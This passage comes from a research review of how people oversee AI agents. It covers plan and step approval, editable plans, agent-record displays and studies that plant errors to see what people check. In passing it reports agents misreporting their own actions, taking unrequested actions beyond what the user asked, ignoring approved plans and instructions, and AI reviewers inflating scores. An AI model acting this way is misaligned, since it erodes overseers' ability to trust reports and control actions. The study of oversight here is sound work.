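The agent working alone received only the opening request, while the joint version could also use everything the person said later. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning more about what the person wanted, and little from catching mistakes. Users may also have favoured a plan they had helped to make.

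A second set of tests replaced the person with a language model that had hidden information about the user's preferences. The pairs often ran out of steps before finishing. Among finished travel plans, those made by pairs scored higher than those made by the agent alone, but the comparison changes when unfinished plans count as zero. Each table cell gives the figure for the agent alone, then for the agent with a simulated user.

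| Language model | Plans finished | Quality of finished plans (0 to 1) | Quality with unfinished plans as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3%, then 73.5% | 0.59, then 0.67 | 0.52, then 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98.0%, then 85.3% | 0.62, then 0.70 | 0.60, then 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0%, then 94.1% | 0.58, then 0.68 | 0.57, then 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5%, then 70.6% | 0.65, then 0.71 | 0.48, then 0.50 |

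By this stricter measure, which multiplies the first two columns, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much from working with someone. Pairs failed mostly because the agent ignored messages or repeated steps. Real people prevented this and finished every task, which suggests that part of the human's contribution was keeping the agent on course.

### Who led when either side could

Because neither side had a fixed role in these sessions, Shao and colleagues could measure who took the lead. A language model marked each message that directed the work or established a shared understanding. The balance between the two sides is −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q), where p is the person's share of those messages and q is the agent's. It is 1 when both sides lead equally and 0 when only one leads. A split of 70% to 30% gives 0.88, and 84% to 16% gives about 0.63.

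Those are also the averages for travel planning (0.88) and related work (0.63), while data analysis averaged 0.74. Satisfaction was also lowest for related work, at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for travel and 4.1 for data analysis. Researchers have firm views about how to organise their field's literature, and they often had to instruct the agent step by step. In data analysis, people were happy to let the agent write and run the code while they thought of new questions. So experts may end up leading because the agent can't follow their intentions well enough, which is more tiring than choosing to lead.

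The measure counts only messages, so an agent that rewrites half the plan without comment is recorded as taking no initiative. Users also acted without sending messages. Between 21% and 32% of their actions were direct ones, such as editing the text or running a search, and the share was highest for related work.

In a smaller comparison, Shao and colleagues used the same agent throughout and changed only when the person and the agent could act. Twenty professional travel planners and 20 data analysts each tried the ordinary version and one that required turn-taking. Satisfaction was higher without turns, at 3.95 against 3.55 for travel and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis. In each group, 70% preferred the version without turns. A 14 to 6 split in a group of 20 could still be chance (p is about 0.12), although both groups favored the same version. Task scores barely differed. This is the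 cleanest test here of the rules for taking the lead, and it suggests that people value being able to step in while the agent is working.

Participants also had reason to step in. The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%. Some agents did not report what they were doing or summarized their work poorly. Newer models may fail less often than these 2024 models, but a person who supervises through summaries needs those summaries to be accurate.

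### Directing research from checkpoints

In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025), a person has little room to intervene. The person supplies a research idea, and a group of AI agents reviews the literature, plans and runs machine-learning experiments, and writes a paper. In autonomous mode, the agents do all this without stopping. In co-pilot mode, the agents still do the work, but they stop after each stage so the person can let them continue or make them repeat the stage with notes, for example to include a missing paper.

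Outside reviewers gave the papers made with checkpoints an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous ones. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.9. The comparison is rough because the autonomous papers came from three language models, while most of the papers made with checkpoints came from one of them, o1-mini. If only o1-mini's autonomous papers are counted, the gain in the overall score is the same, but the gain in quality falls from 0.75 to 0.45 on a four-point scale. The sample was also tiny. The published averages are consistent with four researchers making two papers each.

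The human feedback seems to have improved the execution more than the ideas. Scores rose for technical quality, soundness and clarity, but hardly changed for significance or contribution to the field. Outside reviewers gave autonomous o1-mini papers 3.2 out of 5, while the people who gave feedback at the checkpoints rated the experiments in their own papers at only 2.4. They had trouble getting the agents to follow their plans exactly, and reviewers who didn't know those plans couldn't notice when a paper departed from them.

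In autonomous mode, AI reviewers scored each draft, and an agent used their scores to decide whether to revise the paper or finish. These reviewers gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for accepted papers, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. An agent that relies on such scores will tend to stop revising too early. The follow-up project, *AgentRxiv* (2025), ran its experiments in autonomous mode, so it provides no further evidence on the value of the checkpoints.

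### Which decisions stay with the person

In all of these systems the person sets the goal, and in most the person can reject the result. The steps in between vary a great deal.

| Arrangement | What the person still decides | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search assistant that steers | Every choice in the plan | Which considerations to raise, and when |
| Coding agent | The request, the corrections and when to accept | Which files to change and how |
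| Human Tool | Preferences, trade-offs, permissions and final approval | The order of work and when to ask |
| Collaborative Gym | Anything the person chooses to take over | The rest, including when to ask |
| Agent Laboratory with checkpoints | The research idea, and whether to repeat each stage | How to carry out each stage |

When the AI leads, the person is most likely to keep decisions about taste and permission, because the AI can't make them well without the person. The AI mostly takes over decisions about method and about which options to show the person. Its choice of options limits even the decisions that the person keeps.

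Being able to reject a result gives people less control than being able to direct the work. Researchers using Agent Laboratory could send any stage back, but they still struggled to get what they wanted. Users of Collaborative Gym could fix a paragraph themselves, and they did this most in the task they knew best. Being able to edit the work directly matters more for experts, who can often correct a problem faster than they can explain it.

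When the AI decides when to ask, the person's role also depends on what prompts it to ask. Horvitz's rule and the checkpoint model of Zhou and colleagues both account for the chance that the AI is wrong. In Human Tool, the AI asks when the person can contribute creativity, private knowledge or permission, but not because it doubts its own work. If such a system misread the date of the Lisbon conference, it would have no reason to ask about it, because reading a date requires none of these contributions.

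## Experiments that vary which stages the human approves

A designer can have an agent ask for a person's approval at two stages, which gives the person a chance to catch a mistake, such as a misread date, before it does damage. With plan approval, the person reviews the agent's intended steps before it takes any of them. With step approval, the agent proposes one action at a time and waits for consent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls these plan preview and step confirmation.

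A person sees different things when approving a plan than when approving a step. The plan for the Lisbon trip might include "book a hotel near the venue for two nights", so the traveller can correct the number of nights. But the plan can't name the hotel, because the agent hasn't searched yet. With step approval, the traveller sees the hotel and its price but may not notice that the trip lacks a return flight. The experiments here concern what the person can see and change when the agent stops, whereas Zhou and colleagues modelled how often it should stop.

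### Six errands with a simulated assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing and step approval separately and together. In the study, 248 people completed six simulated errands in random order with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, the language model behind early versions of ChatGPT. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

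The assistant first wrote a numbered plan with details under each main step. It then turned each main step into exactly one action, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. The researchers assigned people to four groups of 60 to 64, one for each combination of automatic or user-edited planning and automatic or user-approved execution.

People who controlled the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two, but they could not return to the plan once execution began. People who controlled the execution saw each proposed action with its details. They could let it proceed, describe what was wrong and have the assistant try again, or override it by picking an action from a list and filling in the details themselves. They could also have the assistant redo an action if they disliked the result.

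Three errands began with flawed plans because He and colleagues chose them that way. The table shows the share of runs that ended with the right result, including runs with harmless extra actions such as an additional flight search.

| Errand | Initial plan | No involvement | Step approval | Plan editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
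| Credit card payment | Flawed | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| TV repair | Flawed | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Alarm | Right | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Flights | Right | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | Right | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, but the averages combine gains on some errands with losses on others. The clearest loss was on the alarm errand. The plan set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, cancelled Thursday's, and set a new one for 8:00 on Thursday evening. This matched the request exactly, but accuracy fell significantly when people could edit the plan. Editing also lowered the quality of the other two plans that were correct at the start. Perhaps people took the editing tools as a hint that something needed fixing. Of the 121 people who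 could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they used the delete button more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined.

The assistant sometimes completed a task despite a flawed plan. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full number of a card that the user had identified by its last five digits, but 78% of the fully automatic runs still succeeded, and no form of user involvement raised that rate. The repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the assistant's available actions. In He and colleagues' sample run, the assistant submitted the repair request twice. Accuracy on the repair task was highest with both kinds of user involvement, but the difference was not significant.

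Plan editing seems to have hurt when people could not also approve steps (0.54 to 0.47) and helped slightly when they could (0.53 to 0.56). People may have used step approval to repair their own bad edits, but He and colleagues tested each kind of involvement separately and did not test this interaction. They also report an average of 0.58 for people with both kinds of control, which excludes runs in which editing made the plan worse. That figure is useful for studying execution, but it overstates the value of involvement because it leaves out much of the harm.

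### A missing sale and a wrong itinerary

In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan had two main steps, logging in and carrying out the transactions, with the purchase and the sale listed under the second. Because the assistant took only one action for each main step, it logged in, bought the euros and stopped without making the sale.

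The solution was to split the second step in two, which only people who controlled the plan could do. About 14 of those 121 people got the right result. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but the plan listed both transactions and looked complete. Anyone who checked it against the request without considering how the assistant would carry it out would have found nothing wrong.

Step approval alone did not help any participant correct the assistant's omission. The assistant correctly proposed logging in and then buying the euros, but it never proposed the sale. Participants therefore had no wrong action to reject, and those who noticed the missing step had no way to add it. Step approval is thus better suited to catching a wrong action than a missing one.

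The trip task had the opposite problem, because the plan was good but its execution often went wrong. The user wanted a week in Japan with a list of sights, a visit to Nara's deer park on October 4th, and hotels for no more than 10,000 yen a night. The plan was to draft some itineraries, have the user select one, and book the hotels. People reviewed this plan before the itineraries existed. During automatic execution, the assistant selected the itinerary itself, usually chose one that didn't match the request, and then booked hotels for that route.

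Step approval let people see the selection before the assistant booked the hotels. About 28 of the 124 people with step approval ended up with the right trip, compared with about 6 of the 124 without it. This was the only errand on which step approval significantly improved accuracy, but most people who had it still got the wrong trip. To catch the bad itinerary, they had to compare it with a long request, and they could click "Proceed" without doing so.

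Of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended with the wrong result. Judging by the accuracy figures, the trip errand accounts for at least 100 of these failures, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on whether that errand is included.

### Trust that did not track quality

At each stage, He and colleagues asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the assistant to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. They counted trust in the execution as calibrated if the person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

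Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Someone who trusted every unedited plan would also score 0.50, because half of the plans were flawed, and most people came close to doing this. The published figures imply that, among people who could not edit, an average of 87% trusted the plans, whether flawed or correct. Being able to edit did not improve calibration on any errand, and it significantly worsened it for the alarm plan, apparently because some people damaged the plan and still trusted it.

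People were somewhat better at judging the execution than the plan, but approving steps did not help them judge it. Average calibration was between 0.64 and 0.66 in every group. On the currency errand, 11% of the group with no involvement distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution. Many people evidently found it easier to notice that the sale had not happened than to foresee the failure before the assistant bought the euros.

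Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving steps took more effort. People became less confident in whichever stage they had taken part in. The calibration scores show no sign that confidence fell more for incorrect plans and results than for correct ones, which could have made the drop useful.

### What carries over to newer agents

The success rates are out of date. In nearly half of the failures that followed a top-rated plan, GPT-3.5 could not produce a valid action, a problem that is much rarer with the agents of late 2026. The flaw in the currency plan came from a rule that allowed one action per step, whereas current agents can take many actions towards one goal.

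Editing plans also becomes less worthwhile as flawed plans become rarer, because people have fewer chances to improve a plan and more chances to spoil one. Among people who approved steps, those who could also edit the plan were about 9 points more accurate on the three flawed plans and 3 points less accurate on the three correct ones. If those effects held elsewhere, editing would raise average accuracy only when more than about a quarter of plans were flawed. That threshold is rough, since it rests on six errands and the differences were mostly not statistically significant. A stronger agent might also question a bad edit before acting on it, which would make editing less risky.

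A bad plan can still make newer agents perform worse. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix software problems with one of four language models. A standard plan improved the results, but a poor one made them worse than no plan.

The findings about people probably apply to newer models better than the success rates do. GPT-3.5's flawed plans were convincing enough that people trusted them as much as its good ones, and newer models write at least as fluently. People may also check less as agents improve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and interviewees tended to become less involved as their confidence in the agent grew.

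A more recent experiment on step approval used scripted agent actions, so its results do not depend on any model's planning ability. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% of the group allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group allowed 32% of the actions that went beyond the request.

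Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was at work. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. They blocked 40% of such actions overall, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action individually. Yan assigned some extra people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that people given the chance to decide early may not use it.

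Plan approval also depends on the agent following the plan. He and colleagues tied each action to a step, but agents with more freedom can depart from their instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared coding agents' work with 2,053 written project instructions and found average compliance of 59.8%. The agents always followed some instructions and never followed others. Compliance with approved plans may be higher, because these were standing instructions rather than plans someone had just approved.

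### Waypoint

Many developers now approve plans as part of their daily work. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which they study the code and propose changes before editing any files. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed experienced developers. These developers planned with their agents and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched the agents work. The plan is therefore often their last chance to correct a misunderstanding before it affects much of the code.

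In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked ten software practitioners how they used this chance to review plans. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow, a restriction that appeared only in another team's documentation. A list of steps would not reveal this mistake, because it was in an assumption behind the steps.

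Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, to make these assumptions visible. A Waypoint plan includes several things that a list of steps usually lacks:

- The scope of the work, and which code and documents the agent inspected or could not reach.
- The agent's assumptions, each marked as resting on evidence in the code, an outside source, a check still to come, or nothing.
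- Important decisions, with the reasons for them and the alternatives that the agent rejected.
- Criteria for accepting the work, divided into checks that the agent can run and matters that a person has to judge.

Technical detail meant for the agent is hidden unless the developer opens it. The developer can comment on any passage, edit the text, reject an assumption or decision, and add or remove criteria. The agent then revises the plan, and coding starts only after the developer accepts it. Anything the developer does not reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because people might click through a long series of confirmations, but it also lets a developer authorize an assumption without having read it.

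### Sixteen developers and 32 plans

To evaluate Waypoint, Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange bookmarks within a list. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the agent's own plan mode for the other, in varied order. Half worked with Claude Sonnet 5 and half with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers stopped once they accepted a plan, and agents later implemented all 32 plans without human help.

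Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan mode. The developers sent plans back 21 times in each condition, but with Waypoint they raised more points and different kinds of points.

| Developers' requests and comments | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software should do | 7 | 15 |
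| How to build it | 7 | 6 |
| Clarification or further detail | 14 | 25 |
| How the plan is laid out | 12 | 7 |
| How the agent runs the session | 8 | 2 |
| Approval of a particular passage | 0 | 8 |

With Waypoint, the developers spent less of their effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control and better able to judge the plan's assumptions, and they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly, even though the review took more than twice as long.

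It is unclear whether their greater willingness to proceed was justified. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions per session, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. However, participants in the study by He and colleagues also found well-organised plans convincing, and that did not help them tell good plans from bad.

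We can't resolve the question by testing the finished software either, because all 32 versions passed every test of the required features, as did 16 versions that agents built without any plan. A better review therefore could not have raised the score. The tests did miss some serious gaps, though. One version from the ordinary plan mode passed them all despite lacking the planned web and mobile changes.

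Felder and colleagues therefore also traced 51 of the developers' own requests from the accepted plans into the code. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plan mode's plans. Six of the seven failures under the ordinary plan mode involved planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. Much of Waypoint's advantage may come from what happens after approval, since Waypoint's instructions require the agent to run the checks and record evidence for each one. Building the software took 21.7 minutes with Waypoint and 15.0 without it, and cost $4.15 per version instead of $3.29.

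One of Waypoint's two failures resembles the trip to Japan. A developer had required the server to determine a list's sort order and had approved a plan that explicitly ruled out setting it in the browser after the page had loaded. The agent set it in the browser anyway. The plan was correct, and the mistake was visible only in the code.

Felder and colleagues did not plant flaws in the plans, so the experiment shows what developers chose to comment on but not how many mistakes they would catch. The test was also narrow, covering only two features in an unfamiliar program, and most of the developers had no more than five years of experience. They might have questioned different assumptions in code they had maintained for years.

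### Cocoa

Waypoint and the assistant in He and colleagues' study both separate planning from execution, so the person approves the plan before seeing its results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two stages in a document editor for researchers. An agent running on GPT-4o proposes a plan for a question in the document, such as how other scientists have approached a problem. The researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves, and the agent stops when it reaches one of the researcher's steps.

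The researcher can run the plan all at once or one step at a time, correct a step's output, and change later steps. If a change makes the rest of the plan obsolete, the agent proposes a new ending. With this design, someone doing the currency errand could have added the sale when they saw it was missing, and someone planning the trip could have chosen the itinerary themselves.

In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same agent on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, but their ratings of ease of use and of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session looking over output and 15% working on steps and correcting output. With the chat, they spent 54% looking over output and 3% asking for corrections. Several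 checked a list of papers before letting the agent build on it, so that a bad selection would not affect the later steps.

The researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa and reassigned 15. Most gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. Seven then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One often kept the final step because it concerned the project's main new idea, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

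A person who does a step themselves doesn't have to approve the agent's version of it. But to divide the work well, they need to predict which steps the agent would get wrong, and those steps may look routine. In the trip plan, for example, little about the "Itinerary Selection" step suggested that the assistant would choose badly.

Feng and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught or whether the final results were more accurate. The chat window had no editable plan, so the gain in control could have come from seeing a plan at all, from dividing up the steps, or from being able to revise the plan along the way. They acknowledge that they could also have compared Cocoa with an editable plan that people could not run one step at a time. That comparison would help show how much people gain from seeing early results before committing to the rest of the plan.

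## Experiments that plant errors to see what people check

When a researcher runs a step in Cocoa or a developer accepts a plan in Waypoint, the log records that the person agreed, but not whether they would have objected if the work had been wrong. To find that out, experimenters have to know where the errors are.

Ordinary use can't fully show what share of errors people catch, because some errors may go unnoticed by everyone. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracks who caught the mistakes when a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. In three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the mistakes made by one group of agents. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human could judge whether the results made physical sense. These percentages exclude any mistakes that nobody noticed, so the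 human's true share may be lower.

Researchers who plant errors, or choose recorded runs with known errors, can count the errors people miss as well as the ones they catch. In most of these studies, an agent does the work, so the AI's initiative stays high and roughly constant, and the researchers vary either the error or the display people use to review the work. The results therefore show how well people check work an AI has done, but not whether they would check it better if they had led it themselves.

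### An agent that was sometimes wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each task, participants asked the agent to write one function, which it put directly into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before participants could hand it in, but the researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

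In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers varied the order and showed participants their results after the first three tasks.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect.

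| Task | Planted error | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
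| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The average of 39% depends as much on the six errors as on the people looking for them, since the rates for individual errors ranged from 8% to 75%. In the hardest one, the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class that ended at 10:00 and another that started at 10:00 became one long class. Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed in their pilot that the tasks differed so much in difficulty.

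### One missing refund

The charges task shows how someone can check an agent's work and still miss the error. The agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The defective code left out cancelled charges but did not subtract refunds. If a member paid $50 and later got it all back, the code gave a total of $50 instead of $0.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in all 71 tasks with silent defects. The counts in the table cover all six kinds of defect, and the examples show what each outcome could look like in the charges task.

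| How the checking ended | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | Sees them pass and hands in the code | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | Reruns the supplied example, or asks the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested the wrong risk | Tries a $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge, and correctly gets $50 | 5 |
| Misread the evidence | Tries a $50 charge and a $50 refund, gets $50, and sees nothing wrong | 5 |
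| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | Sees that the refund is missing, but hands in code that still gets the total wrong | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | Gets $50, corrects the code, and tests it again | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | Spots the error while reading the code | 2 |

People usually missed the defect because their checks could not have exposed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks that ended badly, the participant never produced any evidence of the error. Laziness is a poor explanation for most of the misses, since people did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Making people run more tests would do little to help, because the code passes a generic test however often they run it. One participant did better after noticing that the supplied example had no mixed-case tags. The participant tried some, and the code failed.

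In the other nine failures, participants had the evidence but misread it or could not repair the code, so better tests would not have helped them. A tool that generates tests could therefore solve part of the problem, but its users would still need to know what the right output looks like.

These counts are approximate because they depend on how the researchers interpreted participants' messages and test code. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

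### Felt, visible and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people feel they have checked. Behavioral oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as reading code, running tests and asking questions. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the planted error. In the 23 tasks with only generic checks, people showed behavioral oversight but not effective oversight.

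Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They left it in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. Confidence stayed high in the second round, even though participants had by then seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong.

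Asking people how thoroughly they checked is a little more useful. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But the rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a single answer from a stranger would be hard to interpret.

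Time looks like a better signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have come after they found the defect, because they then had to correct the code and test it again. Time is also a poor guide to which errors people will catch. Most people fixed the refund error, though they spent an average of only 6.1 minutes on that task, while almost nobody fixed the back-to-back classes, which took 8.7 minutes.

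When participants fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, so more visible activity didn't mean better checking either. They may have been reading or thinking, which would look like inactivity in a keystroke count. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably separated the successes from the failures.

People can be overconfident even when their only job is to judge the AI's output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Since judging was the whole task, the programmers probably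 made these mistakes more because errors were hard to recognise than because they forgot to look for them.

### Skill, experience and a recent failure

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six participants who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of them, compared with 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones (p = 0.041). The beginner and advanced groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because people need to know how code tends to fail to choose a test that will expose a defect. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

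How often people delegated long tasks to AI agents had no detectable link with how well they caught defects. Frequent delegators may have learned to get work out of an agent without learning to tell when the work is wrong, since in ordinary use people often never find out about a silent defect.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second, more of those checks addressed the actual requirements, and participants more often recognised what the results meant. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them something about checking, but it may also have led them to suspect that the experiment contained planted errors. One participant said that the feedback made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The second round may therefore overstate how well people check when they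 have no reason to expect an error.

A visible failure could have a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success may undo this.

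The groups are too small to support this idea on their own. The first figure comes from twelve people and the second from only six. The silent defects also came from different tasks, which matters because one defect was nine times as easy to catch as another. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty (p = 0.02), but they had to estimate that difficulty from the same small study.

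The explanation also doesn't quite fit the rest of the data. If people relaxed after a correct task, their catch rate should have returned to roughly what it was without a recent failure. That rate was 39%, measured when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, but here they caught only 1 in 11. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people even more trusting than they were at the start. But chance is at least as good an explanation, since three more catches among those 11 tasks would have brought the rate to 36%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

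### Searching an agent's record

A programmer can test code, but someone who sends an agent to look something up on the web often has only the answer and a record of the agent's actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use these records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser. The agent made the errors itself, but the researchers had worked out the right answers, so they could count the errors people missed.

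In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent's record contained its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer, and some opened the record only if something in the answer looked wrong. This is an efficient way to find errors as long as they make the answer look odd.

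One task asked participants how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of paying for four visits. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent didn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, so the answer was wrong but plausible. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

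The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Reading the record carefully isn't always enough, because its descriptions can be wrong too. In a task to order a pizza, one participant read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem in the initial study for their checkpoint model, where the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. To catch such an error, a person has to compare the text with the screenshots.

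Even a reviewer who read an AI's full record perfectly would miss some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, though the agents rarely acted on it. In the other 28%, a reviewer would have needed information from outside the record. An AI model classified the runs, so these percentages are rough.

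### Why a sensible process is reassuring

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display gave the answer in a few sentences, with links to the screenshots that supported them. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct.

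| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 min |

We can't tell from these figures which display is best, because each display was tested with its own three tasks, and some tasks were probably harder than others. Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or that they would have done the task the same way.

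That way of judging work can easily fail with an agent, though it is natural with a colleague. An agent can follow a reasonable process, going to the right website and opening the right page, and then copy the wrong price. A flowchart shows the sensible route but hides the bad step. Yet participants also struggled when a display showed them too little of the process. They went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

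### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study tested a display based on the specification. The display kept the full record and added a list of requirements, each with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the participant to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages, which this table converts to counts.

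| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The whole increase came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the ordinary record.

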